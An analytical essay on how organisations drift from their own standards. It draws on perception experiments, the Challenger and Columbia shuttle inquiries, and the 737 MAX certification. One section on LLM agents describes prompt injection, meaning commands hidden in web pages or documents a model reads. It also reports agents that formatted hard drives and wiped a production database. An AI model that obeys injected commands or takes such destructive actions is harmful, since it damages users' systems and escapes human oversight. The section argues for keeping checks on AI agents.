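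This is a rolling baseline, and it has the same weakness as the year-on-year rule for the radiologists. Suppose a county warms by 0.03°C a year and its residents compare each year with the average of the years from two to eight years before. That average matches the temperature five years ago, so the present always seems 0.15°C warmer than normal. After fifty years, the county has warmed by 1.5°C, but the residents still perceive a difference of only 0.15°C.

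Moore and her colleagues also measured the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures kept making people's language more negative after people had stopped remarking on the weather. The harm may therefore continue after complaints stop, and a regulator who relies on complaints could miss it. Twitter users are not a random sample of Americans, and people can stop posting about something they still notice. But the study covers years of ordinary life outside an experiment.

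Liu and colleagues cite a supporting survey in which many Floridians could not detect a rise in local temperature over five years. Their beliefs and party loyalties influenced their sense of the risk more than the temperature did.

### When standards tighten instead

People can become less tolerant as a problem becomes rarer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students a series of 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% over 150 trials and stayed there. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, and when participants acted as an ethics board reviewing research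 proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the doubtful ones.

The first experiment used only 21 students, but the effect recurred in several others. It persisted even when participants were warned that blue dots would become rarer, told to be consistent, or offered a $10 prize for being among the most consistent. The judgments that changed were of dots in the middle of the range, where the colour was ambiguous. In another version, Levari and colleagues made blue dots rare either gradually or all at once and found no significant difference between the two, although the speed of change is central to the frog story. That version had only 37 students in three groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

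Levari and colleagues suggest that this may be why organisations that fight a social problem often fail to see their own success. This failure and a shifting baseline look like opposites but may have the same cause, since in both cases people judge a new instance against recent ones. In a further experiment with 22 students, Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, and the students then called fewer of the doubtful dots blue. This version resembles a creeping harm. As poor readings of scans become more common, a head of department who judges each against the last few hundred may stop counting the borderline ones as poor.

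Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback reverses the effect. Earlier research on airport screening had shown that people miss more weapons when weapons are rare, which seems to contradict the blue-dot result. Lyu's team repeated the dot task online and analysed results from 51 people. Without feedback, people called more of the doubtful dots blue once blue dots were rare. When they saw after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer of them blue. A second experiment with 48 people and rounded or bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the feedback round first stayed stricter afterwards.

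Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people notice that they are saying "yes" less often and may compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they can see their mistakes, and because most mistakes are false alarms when targets are rare, they say "yes" less. By the same reasoning, if a harm became more common, more of the mistakes would be misses, and people who heard about them should start to count more doubtful cases as harmful. Lyu and colleagues did not test this prediction.

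| Harmful cases become | Feedback on each judgement | Expected effect on doubtful cases | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer | No | People count more of them | Levari and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues |
| Rarer | Yes | People count fewer of them | Lyu and colleagues, airport screening studies |
| More common | No | People count fewer of them | One experiment by Levari and colleagues |
| More common | Yes | People count more of them | Prediction only |

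Feedback in real institutions is rarely as balanced as it was in these experiments. An inspector who raises a false alarm usually hears about it within days from an annoyed manager. If she overlooks a slow harm, she may not hear about it for ten years, if ever. This would probably teach her to raise fewer alarms even as the harm grows.

### How the meaning of "AI safety" has widened

Public categories can also widen while the underlying problem grows. The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts of harm such as bullying and trauma. A concept creeps vertically when it expands to include milder cases and horizontally when it expands to new kinds of cases. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child, but now includes one-off incidents and the shunning of adults at work.

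Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has expanded both horizontally and vertically. They start from safety science, the engineering discipline behind standards for cars and power stations, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. The word has expanded horizontally in discussions of AI, where it now also covers biased decisions, damage to democracy and human extinction. It has expanded vertically from severe psychological injury to everyday emotional wellbeing.

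They compare examples from government documents, research papers and advocacy with the engineering definition. They don't count how usage changed from year to year, so part of the contrast may reflect differences between two professions rather than change over time. They argue that the concept grew mainly because AI systems began to cause new kinds of harm on a larger scale, whereas Levari's participants widened their category when there was less to find.

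Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether expanding the meaning of safety is progress. The expansion clearly helps with creeping harms, because many of the additions, such as the erosion of democratic institutions, are slow and would never have counted as accidents. Fearnley and Habli also expect that developers who claim a system is safe will have to say which harms they mean. They include growing quarrels within the field among the costs, and quote the philosopher John Tasioulas's complaint that an international declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

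Widening a definition also makes trends harder to read. If a regulator starts to count distressing chatbot conversations as safety incidents, the total will rise even if nothing else has changed. As with fish stocks, the regulator can keep publishing figures based on the old definition beside the new ones.

### From a short task to a decade

Liu's participants finished in about two minutes and saw eighty winters on one graph, whereas a resident would have lived through them one at a time. Liu and colleagues accept that people might respond differently to data that arrived year by year. Most participants in the other experiments were students or online workers, and they decided alone. Members of an organisation talk each other into accepting a change, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes in her account of NASA before the Challenger disaster.

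Some of these differences suggest that the experiments understate the problem. Everyone in Levari's study saw the first dots, whereas a hospital replaces its staff, and newer staff didn't see the earlier cases. Other differences suggest that the experiments overstate it. Levari's students had only their own judgement, while a hospital can keep old scans and scores, and its inspectors can take a month over a decision. The experiments are better evidence that individual judgement has this weakness than of how far an institution will drift because of it.

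These experiments cast doubt on some simple remedies. Warning people, telling them to be consistent and offering a small prize all failed to stop their category of blue from shifting. In control experiments, Lyu and colleagues found that showing people examples made no difference to the shift either. A computer that counted every dot above a fixed colour value would not have drifted, so an organisation should use a fixed numerical rule for counting wherever it can. Where people have to make the judgement, a manager could mix old cases with an agreed classification in with new ones, and tell reviewers promptly whenever they depart from it. Lyu and colleagues' results make this worth trying, but they come from experiments with dots and shapes.

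### Showing a decline so that people see it

Liu and colleagues recommend that climate scientists set a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions and show people when conditions cross it. A hospital could do the same with its radiologists. On a chart of their scores, which fall 1% a quarter, each new point looks much like the one before. If the hospital instead recorded whether their average score was above 90, the record would show ten passes and then only failures.

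But such a record shows none of the decline in the first ten quarters. Liu's lake graphs avoided this problem because the researchers set the chance of freezing at one half in the middle of the period, so the mix of "yes" and "no" changed throughout. The hospital could get a similar record by testing each radiologist separately and reporting how many score below 90. The weakest readers would fall below 90 first, so the count would start to rise while the average still looked acceptable.

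A yes-or-no record can also mislead people about the cause. An official who thinks skill collapsed in the eleventh quarter may blame something that happened that spring, such as a software update, and overlook years without practice. Publishing the curve beside the record would let her check when the decline began. Liu and colleagues measured only how serious people thought a change was, so it is still unknown whether a more striking display would lead anyone to act.

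## Accident inquiries and the normalization of deviance

Unlike the participants in those experiments, who judged alone and left no record of their reasons, NASA's engineers discussed each fault with colleagues, wrote down why they thought it tolerable and signed the result. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, and engineers had known for years that these joints did not work as designed. Diane Vaughan studied why NASA had kept flying and published her answer in 1996 in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the book popularised the term "normalization of deviance", which means that an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standard because none has yet led to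 disaster.

### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The first warning came in a 1977 test, when the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, which loosened the seal. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. In 1978 he drafted a memo warning of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The commission found no reply to it or to a second memo a year later.

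In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring 0.28 inches thick. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty meant to shield the ring. It began testing better ways to apply the putty, and the shuttle kept flying.

Vaughan found that the same steps recurred as the problem continued. Managers formally acknowledged a possible danger, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard shifted without anyone deciding to change it, like the rolling baseline in the radiologists' case. The top-level review didn't consider the first erosion before the next launch because nobody had reported it.

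The 1981 erosion was the deepest anyone ever found on a first ring in this kind of joint, so later erosion fell within the range it had set. But NASA came to accept damage on more flights, and damage of a more worrying kind. After a launch in January 1985 that followed three unusually cold nights, engineers found that gas had got past the first ring and reached the second. They still judged the joint safe because the erosion of the first ring was within past experience, the second ring was unharmed, and they thought such cold unlikely to return.

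In *System Effects*, a later chapter on both shuttle accidents, Vaughan explains why the engineers stayed confident. Flights without damage often followed one with damage, which seemed to confirm that the latest fix had worked. The cold of January 1985 seemed to be a freak event. Once damage was common, the engineers even took it as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. Senior managers knew about the erosion but depended on the project engineers to tell them how serious it was, so the reviews that should have challenged the engineers' conclusions mostly relayed them. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy.

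The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees, writing in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that analysis and successful flights had convinced the engineers that it was safe to fly. In her favour, NASA grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over faults that it did regard as dangerous. But Ray's memos show that not everyone was convinced, and several of Thiokol's engineers objected the night before the launch. The remedy depends on what the managers believed. If they knowingly took a large risk, they needed someone to stop them, but if they sincerely believed the risk was small, someone needed to check that belief against data they hadn't looked at.

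### Seven damaged flights and seventeen others

That night the forecast for the launch was 31°F, far colder than for any earlier flight, and 34 people at three sites discussed it by telephone. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley described the discussion in a 1989 article, whose introduction Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students. An important exhibit was a chart of O-ring damage against temperature that showed only the seven flights with damage, because the participants thought that flights without damage gave no information about the effect of temperature. The coldest of the seven, at 53°F, had the most damaged rings, but the warmest had two damaged rings, and the points formed a rough U. The participants concluded from this that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect, and Thiokol eventually recommended the launch.

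The commission's count, printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), includes the missing flights. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident. O-rings were damaged on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every colder launch.

| Air temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights with none found |
|---|---|---|
| Below 61°F | 3 | 0 |
| 61°F or above | 4 | 17 |

(One of the 17 is a flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, so statisticians usually work with 23 flights.)

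The engineers' chart covered only the middle column, where damage looks about as common in warm weather as in cold. With the last column added, the damage rate is 100% for the cold launches and 19% for the others. If temperature made no difference, there would be less than a 2% chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage. The commission chose its dividing line after the accident, so this figure slightly overstates the evidence, but Dalal and his colleagues also found strong evidence of a temperature effect when they used each flight's joint temperature.

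Cherry asks what would have happened if only one ring, instead of two, had been damaged on the warmest of the seven flights. The U shape would have mostly disappeared, and the participants might have reached the right answer even though they were using the wrong chart.

Even the full record stops at 53°F. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, consider extrapolating from there to 31°F the main problem. Dalal and his colleagues estimated the chance of catastrophic joint failure as at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F, but any estimate for 31°F depends on how the model behaves 22 degrees below its coldest observation. Some participants in the call had proposed waiting until the temperature rose above 53°F. That limit required no estimate of the risk, because it only kept the shuttle within conditions it had already survived.

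### Foam strikes and a trigger that managers could close

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank during launch and hit Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, again with seven people on board. Part Two of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), traces the history of foam strikes and finds that it followed the same course as the history of the O-rings.

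The shuttle's original specification allowed no foam to come off the critical parts of the tank. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged more than 300 of the shuttle's heat-protection tiles, and technicians had to replace them. Over the next two decades, shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, and NASA began to treat foam loss as a maintenance issue.

NASA had a trigger for such problems. If managers recorded an event as an In-Flight Anomaly, someone had to resolve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off a ramp at the front of the tank, and managers recorded an anomaly. They closed it once technicians had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork contained nothing about correcting the cause. In 1992 foam from the same ramp caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One office closed its anomaly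 by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another decided that the foam was not a safety issue. In October 2002, after a large chunk of the ramp hit a booster, managers asked for a study instead of recording an anomaly, then let the study's deadline slip until after Columbia's flight.

So the trigger did fire, at least until 2002, and a more sensitive one would have made little difference. The weakness was in how alarms were closed. Managers could close one by repairing the damage or by accepting the risk, and each acceptance made the next one easier. The board compared the engineers' growing body of accepted experience to "an elastic waistband". NASA had even written a rolling baseline into its procedures, where the category "in-family" could include performance outside the limits if engineers had seen it before and the programme approved.

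The board's agreement with Vaughan is weaker support for her theory than it appears, because she worked on its staff while it wrote the report. But NASA's own documents record the foam decisions and show that the classifications became milder. The board also noted that booster engineers had written a series of increasingly worried memos before Challenger, but it found no such series about foam.

NASA made many reforms after 1986, including databases to record anomalies and track trends. But in 2003 the board found no systematic procedure for monitoring trends, and NASA took surprisingly long to assemble the figures the board requested. The safety offices still depended for funding on the programmes they were supposed to check. A similar dependence also matters in the history of the Boeing 737 MAX.

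### Drift without a decision

Vaughan's account relies on meetings at which people looked at a deviation and approved it, but two other accounts do not. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the workload becomes unbearable; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers cut costs to keep work away from the first boundary, and staff save effort to keep it away from the second. Both pressures tend to move work towards the third. People constantly try small variations in how they do the job, and they keep the ones that save money or trouble. Safety campaigns counteract this movement, but they have to be kept up.

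Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people who designed the berths, set the schedules and decided how many passengers to take each tried to run their own part efficiently, but none could see how their decisions combined with everyone else's. Rasmussen also points out that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by following them exactly. An investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule after any accident.

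The organisational theorist Scott Snook developed the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of how American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994 and killed 26 people. He defines it as "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit had adapted the common rules to its own daily work, which caused no trouble because the units seldom depended closely on one another. On the day of the shootdown the fighters and the helicopters had to coordinate, and each assumed that the others were following the rules.

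The hospital from the earlier example could suffer from all three kinds of drift. If its quality committee approves each year's scores because they are close to last year's, the drift is the kind Vaughan described, and the hospital should examine its past approvals and what it compared the scores with. If no committee meets, but a growing waiting list makes everyone skip practice at reading scans without the software, the drift is the kind Rasmussen described. The hospital should then watch the waiting list and the workload as well as the scores, and try to estimate how much margin is left. The drift Snook described would arise if the day staff stopped reading scans unaided because they believed the night staff still did. Neither group's figures would look alarming, so to catch the problem before the software fails, someone would have to compare what each group does with what the other relies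 on it to do.

These remedies can conflict. If a hospital responds to Snook's work by enforcing every written rule, it adds to the workload, and in Rasmussen's model workload is one of the pressures that lead people to take shortcuts.

### How often accepted deviations end in disaster

Rasmussen's examples include Bhopal and Chernobyl as well as Zeebrugge, and Vaughan and Snook also started from disasters, so none of them can say how many organisations drifted as far without an accident. If nearly every organisation bends its rules, as Rasmussen believes, nearly every inquiry will find bent rules, whether or not they had much to do with the outcome.

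The shuttle records contain some of the missing cases. Vaughan writes that many parts had anomalies on every mission, yet the shuttle flew 87 times between the two accidents without losing a crew. Most of the anomalies NASA tolerated were therefore not fatal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had usable pictures of the left side of the ramp from 72 missions and found that foam had come off on seven. Six of those flights returned safely, and the seventh was Columbia's last.

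However, a short run of safe returns is poor evidence of safety. Two of the six cases were found only when the board made NASA search its old film, so the agency knew of four before Columbia's last flight. If each loss of ramp foam had a one-in-three chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still have been about a 20% chance of four safe returns in a row. NASA's managers could not have told from that record alone whether foam loss was a minor nuisance or a very serious hazard, and they had never tested what ramp foam would do to the leading edge of a wing.

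A better test of the theory would choose many organisations for some reason other than an accident, then follow them for years to see whether those that kept widening their limits had more serious accidents. Some airlines already collect suitable data by having trained observers sit in the cockpit on routine flights and note departures from procedure, whether or not anything goes wrong. Near-miss reports are easier to collect, but people who have come to see a fault as normal may stop reporting it, so the reports may omit the cases the theory is about. Computer models can't supply the missing data. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* uses a simulation to reproduce the drift that Rasmussen described, which shows that his account is coherent but not how often real organisations behave that way.

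### Trusting the output of language models

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* on his blog Embrace The Red. The essay applies Vaughan's idea to software built on large language models, especially agents, which can run programs or change files on a user's behalf. A model doesn't reliably follow its instructions, and an attacker can make this worse by hiding commands in a web page or document that the model will read, a technique called prompt injection. Rehberger argues that developers should therefore treat a model's output as untrusted and put security checks between it and anything it can affect. Instead, he says, companies let agents take consequential actions, find that it usually goes well, and gradually drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

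Part of this argument is well supported, namely that AI agents are risky and that their makers know it. Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated prompt injection, and Rehberger cites agents that formatted hard drives and wiped a production database. Companies also sell agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their computers.

Rehberger's essay doesn't show that standards have slipped. To show that, he would need an example of a company that once required a check, saw it fail or get in the way, reviewed the matter and then settled for less checking. He gives no such example, and no figures on how much checking any company did at two different dates. He also allows that developers may be unaware of the danger, in which case they haven't accepted it. A company that never had a strict standard hasn't drifted from one, though its product may be just as dangerous.

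In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short post recommending the essay, Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm large enough to make headlines. His worry fits the shuttle cases, in which years of safe landings made warnings harder to press. But we would also expect a lack of headlines if the risk were small, so the argument needs evidence from inside the companies.

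A developer could supply much of it from its own logs. It could publish the share of its agents' actions that needed human approval each quarter, the date of and reason for every change to the approval rule, and a list of known faults, each marked as fixed or accepted. The developer would have a good defence if the approval rate fell after better safeguards had passed a test, but if it fell because nothing had gone wrong lately, the developer would be reasoning as NASA's managers did about foam.

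## How aircraft certification passed to the manufacturer by degrees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify the design of an airliner before American airlines can fly it. It does not have the staff to check every part, so it lets manufacturers' employees make many of the decisions on its behalf. Over several decades, it gave them a growing share of the work. A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. Both times, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017 without fully understanding that software.

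### From individual designees to a company unit

For decades the FAA individually appointed the designees who acted on its behalf. A designee was often an engineer on the manufacturer's payroll, but the FAA supervised the work. In 2005 a new rule allowed a company to hold the authority itself, and to select and manage the employees who act for the FAA. This arrangement is called Organization Designation Authorization, and Boeing received its authorization in 2009.

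Boeing paid these engineers under both systems, but the new one changed whom they turned to when something looked wrong. After the crashes, the FAA brought together experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), describes layers of procedure between Boeing's designees and the FAA. Designees with a problem first had to try to solve it inside Boeing's unit. They could ask the FAA a technical question about one of its documented methods, but then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation. The experts also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on designees. The FAA had already picked up such signs in its own interviews.

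Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and covered five families of Boeing airliners.

At the start of the MAX project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, the documents that set out how a manufacturer will show that each part of an aircraft meets the rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not find this to be a widespread practice with other manufacturers, so the share was already unusual. The FAA delegated more plans as the project went on. It also delegated the safety documents related to MCAS, which it had at first kept for itself.

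An overstretched office has good reason to hand over work that looks routine. But its engineers learn about an aircraft by checking it, and the experts thought that the FAA's engineers may not have been involved enough to judge whether the MAX complied. Delegation can therefore be hard to reverse, because as the FAA handed over more work, it had fewer people who could take it back.

### A new aircraft on a certificate from 1967

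A second ratchet affected the design. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees in January 2011 that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 and that a new small aeroplane was probably the right answer. That spring American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had decided to update the 737 again.

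Boeing therefore asked the FAA to amend the existing certificate, which brought in the Changed Product Rule. Under this rule, a manufacturer has to show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts the changes affect, meet current regulations. It can leave the rest as it is. Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous 737: 56 to the airframe, 94 to systems, 36 to propulsion and 15 to the payload. The FAA agreed in 2012 that the MAX was a "significant product level change". (By December 2019 the FAA's website was describing the changes as minor.)

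Only a "substantial" change would have required a new certificate. The FAA's guidance on that word covered large structural changes but not changes to software or the crew's role, however many there were.

The manufacturer can also ask to meet an older version of a regulation if the new one would be impractical or would add little to safety. The MAX had exceptions to about 40 regulations, including one on crew alerting. Since 1982, most new airliners have had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. An internal Boeing presentation in June 2012 warned that adding one to the MAX would raise costs, risk delays and require more training for pilots at airlines with older 737s. It proposed telling the FAA that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA eventually accepted this argument. Some experts think such a system might have reduced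 the pilots' confusion before the two crashes.

Boeing's argument grew stronger as the 737 became more successful, because the more old 737s the airlines owned, the more a different version would cost them. Each request for an exception was judged by comparing the cost of one improvement with the benefit of that improvement alone. Nobody had to add up what the aircraft lacked, and the rule set no limit on the total. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety standards.

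The MAX was still far from a 1967 aircraft, because Boeing had brought many parts of the 737 up to newer requirements each time the FAA amended the certificate. The experts concluded that the rule had worked well for separate changes, but not for their cumulative effect or their interactions with each other and the crew.

### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The MAX's new engines were too large to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which can lead to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail.

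Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and extended MCAS to cover that too. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that MCAS had evolved "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". Boeing did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe the extension.

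The Changed Product Rule also did not cover unchanged parts that a new system depended on. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The rule did not require a new assessment of the sensors, because Boeing had not changed them since the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them. But a sensor fault that had been tolerable on the old aircraft could now make MCAS push the nose down. The experts recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change".

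Boeing's safety case also relied on pilots to stop an unwanted activation, assuming that they would recognise the fault in one second and respond in another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in those four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. But the experts found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind these times. The three-second figure dated from an era when crews constantly watched their autopilots, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer. The calculation also covers only a single activation that the crew stops promptly, whereas on the Lion Air flight MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

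The Joint Authorities Technical Review also questioned a probability in the safety assessment. A hazardous MCAS failure had to have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by 10⁻³, the probability that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of flight conditions at the time:

P(system fails) × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷, so P(system fails) ≤ 10⁻⁴

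This let Boeing meet the target with a system a thousand times less reliable than otherwise required. The experts thought the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run.

Some people at the FAA knew about MCAS from briefings and from a short mention in Boeing's 2012 list of changes. Government staff involved in flight tests knew about changes to the system but the engineers responsible for certification did not, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), as reported by Courthouse News. The description of MCAS was also scattered across several certification documents, because many of the MAX's documents were revisions of those for the previous 737. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decided on pilot training was not fully aware of it.

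The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can test that, but an engineer with the full description could have found the weaknesses the review listed, such as dependence on a single sensor.

### What the investigators saw and where they disagree

Four official inquiries examined the certification, with different kinds of access. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the Secretary of Transportation asked the inspector general for a factual history on 19 March 2019, nine days after the second crash. The DOT Office of Inspector General published its main audit report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, in February 2021. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review. A special committee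 set up by the Secretary had already reported in January 2020.

| Inquiry | Access | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Briefings and two weeks with Boeing's compliance documents, but export controls and the rules of accident investigations kept some information back | The FAA followed the Changed Product Rule, which did not deal adequately with cumulative effects |
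| DOT special committee | Interviews with a wide range of people involved in aviation | A new certificate would not have made the MAX safer |
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure | About 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews and information from whistleblowers | FAA oversight was "grossly insufficient" |
| DOT Office of Inspector General | An audit from within the FAA's parent department | Boeing and the FAA followed the process, but its guidance on adding new technology to existing models was inadequate |

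The inquiries disagree mostly about what it means that the FAA followed its own process. In the House report, Democratic staff argue that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the regulatory system is broken. They blame regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, published by AJOT, the two senior Republicans on the issue emphasised that the FAA had followed the process and based its decisions on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. The crashes show that compliance was not enough, but they can't by themselves show whether the cause was capture, too few engineers or a badly written rule, and the record contains evidence of all three.

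The inquiries also disagree about whether a new certificate would have helped. Experts across the industry consistently told the special committee that it would have brought neither more rigorous scrutiny nor a safer aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes a Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX and called this "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have ruled out many of the old exceptions. Both views are opinions about something that didn't happen. But even the special committee, the inquiry most favourable to amended certificates, saw that the FAA wasn't considering the combined effect of many changes over time and wanted it to do so.

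### The case for delegation

Aviation authorities in most countries delegate certification work to manufacturers, whose engineers know the aircraft best. A regulator that did all the checking itself would have to hire a second workforce with the same skills. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that, with enough oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety".

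Defenders can also point out that air travel became much safer during the decades in which delegation grew. By 2019, airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years.

This record is good evidence against the claim that delegation always makes flying dangerous, but weaker evidence about the latest steps. Airliners stay in service for decades, so most of the flights in the record were on designs that the FAA had certified under earlier arrangements. Engines, training and air traffic control were also improving over the same period. In addition, crashes are too rare to show quickly that a design is bad. If a new model made 200,000 flights in its first year and were ten times as dangerous as the average airliner, it would still have about an even chance of getting through the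 year without a fatal crash.

The shortage of staff justifies delegation only up to a point. Even if the FAA can't do all the work itself, it needs enough experienced engineers to decide which work to keep and to check the work it delegates. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that 24 engineers might not be enough for either job.

### Measurements that could have prompted a review

The most useful measurement would probably have been the difference between what MCAS could do and what Boeing first told the FAA it would do. With that first description as a fixed baseline, the FAA could have required a new safety assessment whenever Boeing extended the system to new flight conditions or let it move the stabiliser further or faster. The extension to low speed would have triggered this rule before any passenger flew on the aircraft. Boeing's engineers had the necessary information,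 but the certification documents did not track the change, and the FAA had no objective criteria for becoming more involved when a design changed. Engineers alter aircraft software constantly, so such a rule would need a cutoff to exclude minor changes. The experts note that other authorities publish guidelines on what a manufacturer must bring to them, usually based on how critical or novel a feature is.

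The FAA could also have tracked the share of certification plans that it delegated. It had the records, since investigators later obtained the 40% figure from them, but neither the House committee nor the international experts describe any limit that would have prompted a review. A percentage would be a crude measure because it gives a plan for cabin fittings the same weight as one for flight controls. The FAA could instead have counted the safety-critical documents that it first kept and later handed over, which would have included the ones on MCAS.

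The certificate's data sheet recorded exceptions to current regulations, so someone could have counted them from one version of the 737 to the next. But the record was unreliable. It implied that the whole MAX met a regulation on equipment used by the crew, although Boeing had applied that regulation to only part of the aircraft and had not assessed MCAS against it.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to search its ten years of corrective actions against Boeing's unit, going back to 2009, for recurring problems. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, Boeing, the FAA and the office itself were all identifying relevant problems while the MAX was being certified, so some warning signs were visible at the time.

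One incident had drawn attention to the process. In January 2013 two battery failures led authorities to ground the Boeing 787 worldwide. The grounding ended after three and a half months, when Boeing decided to enclose the battery in a titanium box. The following year the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and the FAA had failed to catch them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found similar failures in the certification of the MAX, which had been under way during the 787 grounding and investigation. As with NASA's anomaly reports on foam, the response fixed the part that had failed but not the weakness in the checking.

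### What Congress and the FAA changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, gives the FAA a say in which of their employees act on its behalf, and restricts the delegation of critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions behind them. These provisions address how MCAS escaped attention, but they do less about the slow growth of delegation because they don't limit the total share of certification work that can be delegated.

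Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quotes the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit as concluding that "much work remains". The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations, but the inspector general could not tell whether the FAA's oversight would identify the next high-risk problem at Boeing's unit.

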